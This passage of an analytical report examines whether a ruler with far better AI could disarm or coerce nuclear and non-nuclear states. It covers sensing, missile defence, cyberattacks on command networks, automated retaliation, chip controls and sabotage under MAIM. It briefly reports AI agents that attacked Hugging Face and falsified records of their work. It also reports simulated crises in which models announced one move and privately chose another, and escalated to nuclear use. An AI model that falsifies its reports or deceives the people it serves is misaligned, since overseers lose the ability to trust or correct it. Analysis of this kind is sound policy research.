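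Stefanick expects that over the next 20 years new technology will protect submarines more than it threatens them, because sensors and drones are easier to install and maintain near home than in distant waters. Russia and China already keep their missile submarines in guarded seas close to their own coasts. A navy can also jam an enemy's sensors, or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers to create false targets. Fearon reports a colleague's suggestion that, if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States could put its submarines in Lake Superior and Russia could use Lake Baikal.

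National Security Journal reports a Chinese study's claim that an AI-run search could cut a submarine's chance of escaping detection to 5 per cent. Even if that were true at sea and every submarine found were sunk, a country with ten submarines on patrol would have a 40 per cent chance of keeping at least one, assuming each submarine's chance of escape was independent of the others'. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

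### Tracking mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks, which move between tunnels, bridges and other hiding places. Finding them suits AI better, because satellites already collect more images than human analysts can examine. An attacker doesn't need a launcher's exact position if it can narrow the search enough to bomb the whole area.

Lieber and Press (2017) argued that accurate weapons and better remote sensing had already undercut the two traditional ways of protecting nuclear forces, hardening them and hiding them. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) called the hunt for mobile missile launchers "faster, cheaper, and better".

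In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald modelled how satellites, including radar satellites, might follow missile launchers. He concluded that crews can easily keep the launchers survivable today by making simple changes to how they operate. His doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, found that the countermeasures to radar satellites were cheap or already available. Crews can hang netting over roads, drive faster between hiding places and send out decoy trucks. In a crisis, their government could also attack the satellites. None of these countermeasures requires AI as good as the attacker's.

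Even a ruler who was very good at finding and destroying nuclear launchers would probably miss at least one. Suppose he attacks 100 launchers with the same chance of success against each, and the outcomes are independent. The chance that he destroys them all is then that success rate raised to the 100th power.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
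|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

A ruler who would lose ten times what he could gain needs a 91 per cent overall chance of success, so even a 99.9 per cent chance against each of the target's 100 launchers is not quite enough. If the target doubled its launchers, his overall chance would fall to 82 per cent.

Small arsenals are much easier to destroy. If the ruler has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of ten launchers, he has a 60 per cent chance of destroying them all. If his chance against each is 99 per cent, he has a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all. He might not need nuclear weapons of his own to try. South Korea, which has none, already plans to use conventional weapons against North Korea's nuclear forces. The Modern War Institute at the US military academy asks how better AI tracking might affect stability there.

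### Shooting down the missiles

Missile defence would help the ruler most after a first strike, when it would have to stop only the few missiles that survived. Suppose his strike has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of the enemy's 100 single-missile launchers, and his defences stop 90 per cent of the missiles then launched. Each missile has a 0.5 per cent chance of surviving the strike and getting through the defences. The chance that none gets through is 61 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent without defences.

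Missile defences good enough to remove the risk of nuclear retaliation would be very hard to build. A long-range missile travels at about 20 times the speed of sound and takes less than 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. It can release decoys that look like warheads to radar and heat sensors. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment discussed these obstacles in an interview with 80,000 Hours in March 2026. Lalwani thinks American defences could probably stop a single missile but would do far worse against a barrage. Winter-Levy says a possible American system, which would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years, might stop North Korea's missiles but not an arsenal as large as Russia's.

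Pimpale's case for AI rests mainly on cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker can always afford to overwhelm the defence. If AI reduced the interceptor's price to $100,000, the defender would have the advantage, and the ruler could put tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

That price depends on a large saving in physical production as well as in design. Production and delivery, including materials and physical labour, account for 31 to 51 per cent of spending at the two space companies Pimpale examines. Even if AI reduced all other costs to zero, total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. A tenfold fall would also require production to become roughly 70 to 80 per cent cheaper. Pimpale thinks parts could become much cheaper, since much of their price covers design and testing, but he assumes that AI will be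 able to do most engineering work.

Nuclear weapons can also be delivered without missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to travel thousands of kilometres underwater. Fearon suggests that a country worried about missile defence could smuggle small nuclear devices into an enemy country, and points out that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields. Other governments would also see thousands of interceptors going into orbit, which would give them years to prepare alternatives.

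### Disabling command and communications

The launcher calculation assumes that the attacks on each launcher succeed or fail independently, which would not hold if the launchers shared a weakness. Suppose all 100 launchers depend on one command network, and the ruler's AI has a 95 per cent chance of disabling it. On average, five missiles still get away, the same as when he attacked each launcher separately with a 95 per cent chance of success. But the chance that none gets away rises from 0.6 per cent to 95 per cent. In the other 5 per cent of cases, the target can launch all 100.

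The ruler would therefore look for something that many weapons have in common, such as a network, a piece of software or a faulty part. But his own attack could have the same kind of weakness. If he used one AI system to identify all the launchers, a camouflage pattern that hid one launcher from it might hide the others too.

Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks on command systems the most plausible way for AI to threaten a nuclear arsenal, and the hardest to assess. A cyberattack could block launch orders, switch off early-warning systems, or delay the response while the ruler searched for submarines and launchers. Delay matters because many nuclear powers plan to launch on warning, before the attacker's warheads land. According to Pimpale, a submarine-launched missile on a low path could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, and a cyberattack might make the target's leaders doubt their sensors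 for that long.

Nuclear powers try to avoid depending on any single system. American nuclear command uses more than 150 systems. Some countries' command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, where even a direct nuclear hit might not destroy them. Fearon recommends isolating command systems more rigorously from outside networks and protecting radio orders with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. He also points out that a disabled network can recover, so the ruler would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the network came back.

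Getting into the network would be risky because the ruler's AI would probably need access long before the attack, and if the target discovered the intrusion, it would look like preparation for a first strike. Even complete success might not stop retaliation. British submarine commanders carry a letter in which the prime minister may have ordered them to retaliate if their country is destroyed, and Russia reportedly still has a partly automated system that can pass on launch authority when its leaders cannot.

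### What a superintelligence might find

All these obstacles involve known methods, but a superintelligence might discover one that nobody has imagined. Hendrycks and colleagues include "unknown unknowns" in their list of possible superweapons. They also recall that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of harnessing atomic power as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard read his remarks and thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

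Fearon compares this style of argument to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. He argues that if an AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, there is no way to protect against it and little to discuss. That is a good reason not to base policy on the assumption that AI will have unlimited powers, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence couldn't find a way to prevent nuclear retaliation.

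His argument about information is stronger. If a commander chooses a hiding place by tossing a coin in private, no AI can predict the choice, because it lacks the detailed information about the toss that it would need. An attack on a large arsenal also depends on thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse together, so even a brilliant planner could not reliably estimate its chance of success. Fearon cites Edward Geist of RAND, a research organisation, who thinks no computer could combine the sensor data if the defender used enough decoys, though Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far.

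These limits make it very unlikely that the ruler could be certain of avoiding retaliation, but good odds may be enough. If defenders choose a launcher's destination by coin toss, an AI can't predict it, but a satellite can still spot the launcher once it arrives. The Modern War Institute points out that defenders can also use AI to deceive, by adding fake images to a satellite feed or sending out underwater drones that imitate missile submarines. However, they can only do this if they realise in time that they need to.

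Timing is the weakest point in the case for countermeasures. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that America's first Columbia-class submarine, begun in 2020, should be finished in 2031, and that even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. Netting and decoys take much less time. Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether AI progress outpaces other states' ability to adapt. A sudden leap in AI could leave other states vulnerable for a time, though the ruler would still have to test the new technology and train people to use it.

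Such a leap might be hard to detect. Other countries would notice millions of new ocean sensors, but not an AI that had become much better at interpreting data the ruler already collected. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines than most people realised, partly because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow straits to reach the open ocean. Even then, it could not have been sure of destroying all the submarines.

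Fearon's argument is most convincing for a country with a large, varied arsenal and several years' warning, and less convincing for one that has few weapons or doesn't know how much its enemy can see.

The ruler's tolerance for losses also matters. Most academic specialists think that destroying 90 per cent of a Russian or Chinese arsenal would achieve little, because the rest could still devastate the attacker. US policymakers have long placed more value on limiting the damage, since losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A ruler who considered the loss of his own cities acceptable would put a lower value on D in the formula, and so might gamble on a strike that any other leader would reject.

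### What the ruler and his targets believe

Because nobody can test a disarming strike, the π in the formula can only be an estimate. Lalwani asks whether an American president would believe an AI that reported the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon, and be sure enough to act on it. Fearon also thinks a deliberate first strike is unlikely, because few leaders would think the gains worth the risk.

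A personalist ruler might be less cautious, because his advisers may be afraid to question an estimate he likes and he cannot easily check it without the same AI. He would have reason to distrust an AI that reported a 99.9 per cent chance of success, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified some records of their work.

The targets would also have to act on estimates. If a government believes that the ruler will soon be able to destroy its nuclear weapons, it may feel pressure to use them, or to sabotage his AI, while it still can. Knowing this, the ruler has a reason to strike even sooner. These pressures could arise even if both sides prefer peace and the ruler's AI could not actually destroy the weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that beliefs about technological progress, as well as progress itself, can change the nuclear risks that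 states are willing to take.

Fear of a first strike has raised tensions before. The Soviet Union built a computer program called VRYAN to assess the risk of an American nuclear attack. According to *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), the program contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went on higher alert in response to the NATO exercise Able Archer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect AI to increase this danger. Governments that feared losing their weapons would keep them readier to launch, and would have to take more ambiguous signs of attack seriously.

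Many of the measures that protect an arsenal also make an accident more likely. Winter-Levy's examples are driving launchers faster and letting lower-ranking officers order a launch. Missile defence could not stop a state from detonating a hidden stockpile on its own territory. Goldstein and Salib add that a desperate state could threaten to do this, in the hope that the climatic effects would harm everyone.

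Extortion creates a further problem for the ruler, because a capability that depends on surprise is better suited to an attack than to an ultimatum. As with the one-hour blackout, he would weaken his power by proving it, because if he revealed where the target's submarines were, the target would move them. His deadline would also give the target time to disperse its launchers, send more submarines to sea and put its forces on alert.

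### Targets without nuclear weapons

Most countries have no nuclear weapons, so a ruler who threatens one of them risks nuclear retaliation only from another country. Goldstein and Salib argue that nuclear weapons protect their owner's territory but do much less to protect other countries. America's arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, and they doubt that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. A ruler with much better AI could therefore win wars against weaker countries even if every major nuclear arsenal stayed intact.

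Fearon agrees that AI could help a state take territory from a country without nuclear weapons, as early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. But he thinks AI may favour the defender overall once both sides have it, because attacking troops have to cross open ground where AI-guided weapons can find them.

Some countries without nuclear weapons have an ally that promises to use its own in their defence. The ally is less certain to keep that promise than to defend itself, because it would be risking its own cities to protect another country's. Even a partial ability to disarm the ally could therefore help the ruler. If he could destroy 95 of its 100 missiles, the ally might still fire the last five after an attack on its own capital, but it would be less likely to start a nuclear exchange over another country's border province. The country that relied on the promise might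 then build its own nuclear weapons, which would give the ruler another arsenal to find.

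## Whether other states would believe the threat and give in

A government that receives an ultimatum has to judge both the ruler and his weapons. Some facts about the ruler make his threats more credible but his assurances less credible.

### Rulers whom nobody can restrain

In *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), the political scientist Jessica Weeks compares dictators by whether anyone at home could remove them. She found that personalist rulers start more military conflicts than democracies do, whereas dictators who answer to a civilian party leadership are about as cautious as elected leaders. A personalist ruler can often survive a lost war, provided the enemy doesn't depose him. Saddam Hussein, one of her cases, stayed in power for twelve years after losing the Gulf War. A personalist ruler's advisers also owe him their positions and tend to tell him what he wants to hear. Many such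 rulers came to power through violence and expect it to work again.

A victim should therefore take seriously the possibility that such a ruler would fight. But even with a well-earned reputation for starting wars, he could struggle to make anyone believe a particular ultimatum. Leaders often threaten in public so that they would lose support at home if they backed down. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) lists this among the ways of making nuclear threats credible. A ruler who controls the newspapers and the courts risks less by backing down. *Autocratic Audience Costs* (Weeks, 2008) found that states resisted military threats from personalist rulers more often than threats from party-led dictatorships.

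### Fanatics and madmen

A fanatic will not give up his cause for anything, including his own safety. He cares little about what he would lose by carrying out a threat, so other states have good reason to believe he will do it. But his cause may also make his demands endless. If he wants to unite the world under one faith or one party, he will not stop at one province, and the states he threatens can learn this from his speeches.

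Suppose a target loses 10 units with each concession, and the ruler then makes another demand of the same size with fixed probability c. A target that keeps conceding will lose 10 / (1 − c) units on average, which is about 13 if c is 0.25 and 100 if c is 0.9. In the second case, if the threatened harm is also 100, the target gains nothing by giving in, even if it is certain that the ruler would carry out his threat and would spare it between demands.

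The ruler would do best to appear ruthless about one thing and content once he had it. The political scientist Roseanne McManus reaches a similar conclusion in *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (2019). Madman theory holds that a leader can gain by seeming mad enough to carry out a threat that would ruin him. McManus distinguishes leaders who seem to have extreme preferences from those who seem unable to weigh consequences, and leaders who seem mad about one issue from those who seem mad about everything. Drawing on the cases of Hitler, Khrushchev, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi, she argues that extreme preferences about a single issue help most.

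Hitler had this advantage while other governments could believe he wanted only to unite German speakers in one state. He lost it in March 1939, when he occupied the Czech lands, where most people were not German. Later that month, Britain promised to support Poland. His willingness to fight was no longer in doubt, but the states he threatened now expected that no concession would satisfy him.

The wider evidence on whether seeming mad helps a leader coerce other states is mixed. McManus's statistical study, *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2021), found that leaders with a reputation for madness were worse at deterring challenges. In a crisis, the reputation sometimes hurt them and helped only under certain conditions. Joshua Schwartz's survey experiments, *Madman or Mad Genius?* (2023), found that seeming mad gave a leader some bargaining advantage abroad but reduced his support at home. A personalist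 ruler can worry less about public approval, but he still has to worry about generals who start to doubt they would survive his decisions.

### When carrying out the threat pays

After a refusal, carrying out the threat usually won't get the ruler what he demanded. A blackout does not hand him the province. He might still weaken an enemy or frighten other states into obeying him later. Let B be the value of these benefits, r the chance of retaliation, and L what retaliation would cost him. Carrying out the threat pays only if

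B > r × L

Suppose B is 5, r is 0.1 and L is 100. The ruler's expected loss is 10, twice what he would gain, so a target that knew these figures would treat the threat as a bluff. The table shows what happens when one of these figures changes.

| Situation | B | r × L | Does carrying out the threat pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 5 | 10 | No |
| AI reduces the chance of retaliation to 4 per cent | 5 | 4 | Yes |
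| The ruler cares little about his country's losses, so L is 40 | 5 | 4 | Yes |
| Other governments are watching, and frightening them is worth another 10 | 15 | 10 | Yes |
| The target could do ten times as much damage in return | 5 | 100 | No |

The second row describes the most direct way for AI to make the ruler's threats believable, but its use in extortion is limited. An attacker can make retaliation much less likely by hiding his identity, because the victim doesn't know whom to punish. But an extortionist has to identify himself so that the victim knows whom to obey. Once he has made his demand, the victim can guess who caused a blackout without forensic evidence.

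The third row describes the ruler who accepts any cost. His threat is credible only if others know how little he cares about his losses. If a target thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that he is such a ruler, and is sure that any other ruler would back down, it should put the chance of punishment at 30 per cent. Ordinary rulers have good reason to pretend that they would accept any cost, so a target has less reason to believe a ruler who really would.

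### Letting a machine decide

A ruler whose threat is not worth carrying out could commit himself in advance, as Ellsberg suggested, so that he can no longer back down. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that automation would let him do this. A computer will carry out its instructions however disastrous the results, unless its programmers have programmed it to take those results into account, so a leader who puts one in charge of launching nuclear weapons removes the main reason to think he is bluffing. They compare this to a driver in a game of chicken throwing his steering wheel out of the window.

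The Soviet Union built a partly automated system of this kind, called Perimeter or the "dead hand". Once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost its communications link to the leadership, it transferred the authority to launch to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker, who made the final decision.

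The Soviet dead hand is an imperfect precedent for extortion. It was meant to retaliate after an attack, which other states already expected the Soviet Union to do. The Soviet Union also kept it secret during the Cold War, so it can't have made Soviet threats much more believable. And it had to detect nuclear explosions, which are relatively simple for sensors to register. A machine that enforced an ultimatum would have to determine whether the victim had complied, and sensors can't easily show whether an army has left a province or hidden some of its men there in civilian clothes.

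If the ruler's machine failed to detect a refusal, other states would take his next threat less seriously, and if it attacked a country that had complied, nobody would trust his next promise. In principle, he could program it to spare any country that obeyed, which would commit him to his promise as well as his threat. For this to work, the threatened country would have to believe that the program did what he claimed and that he could not change it later.

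He would also have to give up the ability to stop the machine. As long as he can stop it, the victim can expect him to do so when the deadline passes, since carrying out the threat would still leave him worse off. If he really cannot stop it, he is betting that the victim will give in. Suppose the concession is worth 10 to him. With the starting figures in the table, carrying out a refused threat leaves him 5 worse off overall, so he comes out ahead on average if the victim gives in more than a third of the time. Against the target in the last row, he would be 95 worse off, and the victim would have to give in more than 90 per cent of the time.

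The threatened state can also give up its ability to back down, by automating its retaliation or publicly giving its commanders orders that it can't recall. Whichever side commits itself first has the advantage, provided the other finds out in time. If both do so without knowing about the other, neither can prevent the attack and retaliation that follow.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether people find automated threats more believable. They gave British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and warns NATO countries against certain kinds of help. Participants were randomly assigned to read an ambiguous threat, an explicit nuclear threat that people would carry out, or an explicit nuclear threat that an automated system would carry out. They found both explicit threats more credible than the ambiguous one and were more willing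 to give in to them. There was some evidence that the automated threat was more effective than the one left to people, but the researchers call this evidence "somewhat inconsistent".

Automation also had drawbacks for the coercer. The public saw Russia as more dangerous, and was more willing to spend money on the military, after the automated threat than after the ambiguous one. Members of the public also thought an automated system more likely to cause an accidental nuclear launch, although members of Parliament did not. The experiment shows how people answer a questionnaire about a threat meant to keep their country out of a war. Participants were not asked to surrender anything of their own, and they did not have to wonder whether the automated system existed.

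### Proving a hidden power

In a real crisis, the threatened state would have to wonder whether the ruler's AI could do what the ruler claimed. Governments can photograph missile silos from space and watch missile tests, so they have a fair idea of what a nuclear power could do to them. They can't judge an AI's abilities this way. Data centres are visible, but a building full of chips looks the same whether or not the model inside can break into a power grid.

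A ruler without a weapon can claim to have one, and governments know it. Suppose a target government thinks that half of all rulers in his position would have the weapon he describes, and that those without it would make the same claim. The target then learns nothing from his claim and should still put the chance that he has the weapon at 50 per cent. A demonstration makes the claim more credible if a bluffer would find it hard to stage. If only one bluffer in ten could stage it, and every ruler with the weapon could, seeing it should raise the target's estimate to about 91 per cent.

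Demonstrating a cyber weapon helps the target's engineers repair the weakness it used, but the ruler could reveal less by showing only the result. He might send the energy minister a copy of her own private notes, or name in advance the minute when one substation will fail. Her engineers would then know where to look, but not which weakness he had used. They might still find it, and perhaps others he was keeping for later.

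The ruler most needs to prove that he can repeat an attack. A single blackout doesn't show the victim whether he has many other ways into its systems or has used his only one. The victim can find out by refusing his demands and waiting for the next attack, so its government has a reason to hold out even if the first one frightened it. An AI that kept finding new weaknesses would let the ruler repeat his demonstrations. Each one would make it less likely that he was bluffing, but would also give the victim more evidence about how the AI works.

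The ruler could demonstrate the AI on something harmless, such as a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, without revealing any weakness in other states' systems. If the AI solved it, other governments would learn that he had a very capable model, but they would still have to guess whether it could disable a power grid, let alone a nuclear command network.

Secrecy can also lead to a war that neither side wants. If a ruler has a real weapon but dares not reveal it, the target may reasonably think he is bluffing. Missiles cause this problem less often because the other side can see most of them.

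### Threatening many states at once

A ruler who wants to dominate the world has to threaten many governments, which makes his threats more believable in one respect. If he lets one state defy him, the others learn that they can do the same, so he gains more by punishing the first to refuse than if he were threatening only one, as the fourth row of the table shows.

Each additional state the ruler attacks is another that might retaliate. If he attacks ten states, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of retaliating, the chance that at least one does is about 65 per cent. In practice their decisions would not be independent, because a common threat gives them a reason to act together.

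*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) offers a simple theory of when states combine and applies it to the pressure that the United States has put on Denmark since 2019 to give up Greenland. In its model of a dispute between those two countries alone, the United States always does better by applying pressure, and Denmark then does better by accepting (a payoff of 1) than by resisting (a payoff of 0). Adl and Williams chose these payoffs, so the result illustrates their reasoning but does not prove that pressure works.

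Allies can change this outcome if enough of them join in. Simplifying their model, suppose that stopping the ruler involves total losses of 60, shared equally among the states that resist, and that each of those states gains 10 if he is stopped. A state that resists alone loses 60 to gain 10. If seven states resist, each loses less than 9, so resisting is worthwhile for all of them. But a state that expects the others to stay out should stay out too. Either general submission or general resistance can therefore last, depending on what each government expects the others to do.

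The ruler would want every government to expect the others to give in. He might approach them one by one, keep his terms secret and offer the best ones to whoever complied first. A single ultimatum to the whole world would work against this, because each government would know that all the others were in the same danger, and they would all have the same deadline for agreeing on a response.

### AI models in simulated crises

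No government has yet received an ultimatum backed by a highly capable AI. But researchers have had AI models play national leaders in invented crises, and some of the results seem relevant to whether threats work.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play 21 games as the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers. State Alpha had better technology and more warheads, and State Beta had a larger army and a leader inclined to take risks. Both sides moved at the same time. In each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's move in writing. It then announced what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could be different. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

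At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it went at least this far.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened an all-out nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
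| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Threats seldom worked in the games. Opponents reduced their level of aggression after 25 per cent of the 268 moves that involved nuclear signals, threats or strikes. Nuclear threats since 1945 have had a similar success rate, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because a player could step down a level without granting any demand. No model in any game chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to surrender.

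GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive in games with a deadline. In games without one, it was restrained and lost all four of its games against other models. When the scenario set a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won six out of eight. Two games ended with decisive nuclear strikes on the last possible turn. If governments behaved like this, a ruler would need a deadline to force a decision, but that deadline could provoke the target to fight as time ran out. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario, because the crises differed in whether they had a deadline and when it fell.

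Gemini's games were a small test of madman theory. It was the only model to choose all-out nuclear war deliberately, and it often described its own unpredictability as a tool. Its actions matched its announcements only half the time, while the other two models' actions matched about three quarters of the time. Opponents rated Gemini "not credible" more than twice as often as the others. It won four of its twelve games against the other two models, the worst record of the three.

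The rules of the game explain at least part of these results. Each turn, the more aggressive side gained territory in proportion to how much more aggressive it had been, and a large enough lead won the game. Conceding therefore meant losing territory almost automatically. To imitate accidents, the game also randomly made some nuclear moves more extreme, and this caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. The model had chosen a final warning in one case and a wider but still limited nuclear campaign in the other.

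Adl and Williams ran a much larger simulation of the Greenland dispute. Eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in five-round games. Each round, every player chose one of eight actions, four of which counted as escalation: military posturing, economic pressure, aggressive public statements and threats to leave the alliance. Some games used a neutral prompt. Others used prompts that framed American coercion as a real possibility, or that emphasised international law and Greenland's right to decide its own future.

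In the English-language games, escalation made up 10.7 per cent of actions under the neutral prompt, 10.9 per cent under the legal prompt and 28.6 per cent under the coercion prompt. All eight models escalated more under the coercion prompt than under the neutral one, Claude Opus 4.7 the least and Kimi K2.6 the most. These figures combine all six players, so they include the reactions of victims and bystanders as well as the coercer's moves. The coercion prompt made the games more hostile, but these figures do not measure how often coercion succeeded.

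The data also have a serious flaw. Adl and Williams checked their archive of 3,615 games and classified 1,160 as mock runs, in which a stand-in program produced the answers instead of the AI model. The English sample used for the headline figures still includes 317 mock runs, about one in eight of its games. The problem is worse for their finding that the coercion prompt halved the chance of the United States gaining concessions peacefully. Only 58 games ended that way, and 49 of those were in Danish or Chinese, languages in which Adl and Williams could not confirm that any game was real.

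### Why these games are weak evidence about governments

A model that plays Denmark has no cities to lose and no voters, army or cabinet to persuade. It has been trained on a great deal of writing about the Cold War and produces text that fits the part. People did not play the same game in either simulation, so nobody knows how differently they would have behaved. A 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, which used a US–China crisis without nuclear options, found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

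The results also depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put thousands of versions of 151 nuclear policy scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In crisis scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers. GPT-5.2, one of the eight, used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of its games in Payne's study. A long contest with an opponent offers many more chances to escalate than a single question does, so the two results do not conflict, but neither is a general measure of how warlike the model is.

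Even the same question often produced different answers. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, which may reflect the country's reputation in their training text. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which only one side has nuclear weapons and only the language of the prompt varies. Some models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English. Wording might also influence a real government, but its choice between war and surrender is unlikely to depend on which language its advisers use.

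The experiments are better evidence of the advice that governments might get from AI. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but that models may still shape the assessments and options those people see. A prime minister with ten days to answer an ultimatum might ask her staff for options, and her staff might ask a model. If it behaved as GPT-5.2 did in Payne's games, it could advise restraint at first and then a nuclear strike as the deadline approached. The ruler's staff might also be consulting a model, and he would have less reason than she would to worry about its recommendations.

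## How states could deter, disable or withstand the threat

To stop the ruler from building his AI, governments have to start years before he issues an ultimatum, by keeping chips and models away from him, sabotaging his programme or bombing it. Once he has the AI, they can threaten to retaliate, make their own countries harder to hurt, and agree with each other to refuse his demands.

### Restricting chips and protecting models

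In October 2022 the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China. Such controls work slowly because a ruler can keep using the chips he already owns and can get more from smugglers.

A ruler with fewer chips may still get a good model. Jason Ross Arnold notes in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model with much less money and infrastructure than American companies needed for theirs. R1's release in January 2025 surprised senior officials in Washington. Export controls probably limit how many tasks a ruler's AI can work on at once more than they limit how capable it is.

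If the ruler governed the United States, most of the world's AI chips would already belong to companies under his jurisdiction. Other countries could still stop him from replacing those chips. Taiwan makes almost all the leading chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them. But Taiwan and the Netherlands both rely on American military protection, so they would be taking a great risk by cutting off his supply.

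Cutting off a vital supply can also start a war. In the summer of 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil, and in December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. The political scientist Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, cites Japan as a case of strategic desperation leading a state into a disastrous war. He thinks Chinese leaders might feel similarly desperate if they expected a decisive defeat in the race to AGI.

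Governments can also protect leading models from theft, for instance by requiring companies to keep the weights on a few isolated machines and limit who has access. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes security at most AI laboratories as "remarkably lax". Better security would deny a ruler the cheapest route to the leading model, unless he already controls the company that made it. It would not stop him from downloading an open-weight model.

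Security that keeps thieves out also keeps out spies who want to know how far a project has advanced. For those who want rival powers to be able to see and disable each other's AI projects, Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests not pursuing the highest level of cybersecurity. A government might accept weaker security at its own laboratories if the only spies were cautious rivals. Weaker security would be much more dangerous if spies working for a ruler who sought global coercion could get in too.

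### Sabotage under MAIM

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid to dominate them with AI. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

The argument is that rivals would fear two outcomes. A state that alone had superintelligence and controlled it might be able to disarm all the others. If it lost control, the AI might threaten everyone. Other governments could not safely wait to see which happened, so they would try to disable the project before it was finished.

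The main trigger for sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", Hendrycks and Khoja's term for fully autonomous AI research and development. They think sabotage would clearly be justified if a rival state had a huge fleet of AI systems doing this.

The sabotage would begin with espionage, to find out what the rival was building and where. Hackers or insiders might then secretly corrupt the training process so that the finished model performed badly. If that failed, attackers could openly disrupt the data centres' cooling systems or power supply. Missile strikes on the data centres would come later, and states would threaten targets unrelated to AI only in desperate circumstances. This order would give the rival several chances to stop before the violence grows.

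Hendrycks and colleagues argue that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because each could sabotage the others' projects fairly easily. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the best AI needs hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centres so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. States could also block the supply of new hardware for months or years. Intelligence agencies already spy on foreign technology and prepare ways to disrupt it, so they would not need a treaty or a new doctrine to begin sabotage.

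Hendrycks and colleagues want to add rules that would make this standoff less dangerous. Governments would discuss in advance which projects they could not tolerate and how they would respond. They would build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid hardening AI projects in ways that looked like preparation for a bid to dominate. The threat of sabotage would give each side a reason to accept inspections, which could eventually replace much of the spying.

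Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), unlike nuclear deterrence, states act before they are attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Acting early means a government could sabotage a ruler's AI without first proving that he has harmed anyone, but a government that misjudges the threat would start the conflict itself.

Delaney puts the chance that MAIM will work at about 25 per cent, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, by multiplying three estimates. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down to avoid a world war. These are one researcher's judgements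 about events without close precedent.

The figures would be different for a personalist ruler. Delaney expects the United States to back down partly because its government answers to voters who would rather avoid nuclear war than dominate the world, but this ruler answers to nobody. If the chance of his backing down were 20 per cent and the other figures stayed the same, the overall chance would fall to about 8 per cent. Rivals might be quicker to sabotage a man who openly threatened them. But even if they were certain to fear him and to act, the overall chance could not exceed 20 per cent unless the sabotage worked without his backing down.

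### Whether anyone could tell when to act

States planning sabotage would have to know how close the ruler was to an AI that could threaten them, and Arnold doubts that they could. Chips and data centres are visible, but a better algorithm might bring a sudden advance without any new buildings. The work may be spread over many laboratories, and a breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it. Spying could also raise tensions, because the target can't tell whether the spies are there to watch its progress or steal its model.

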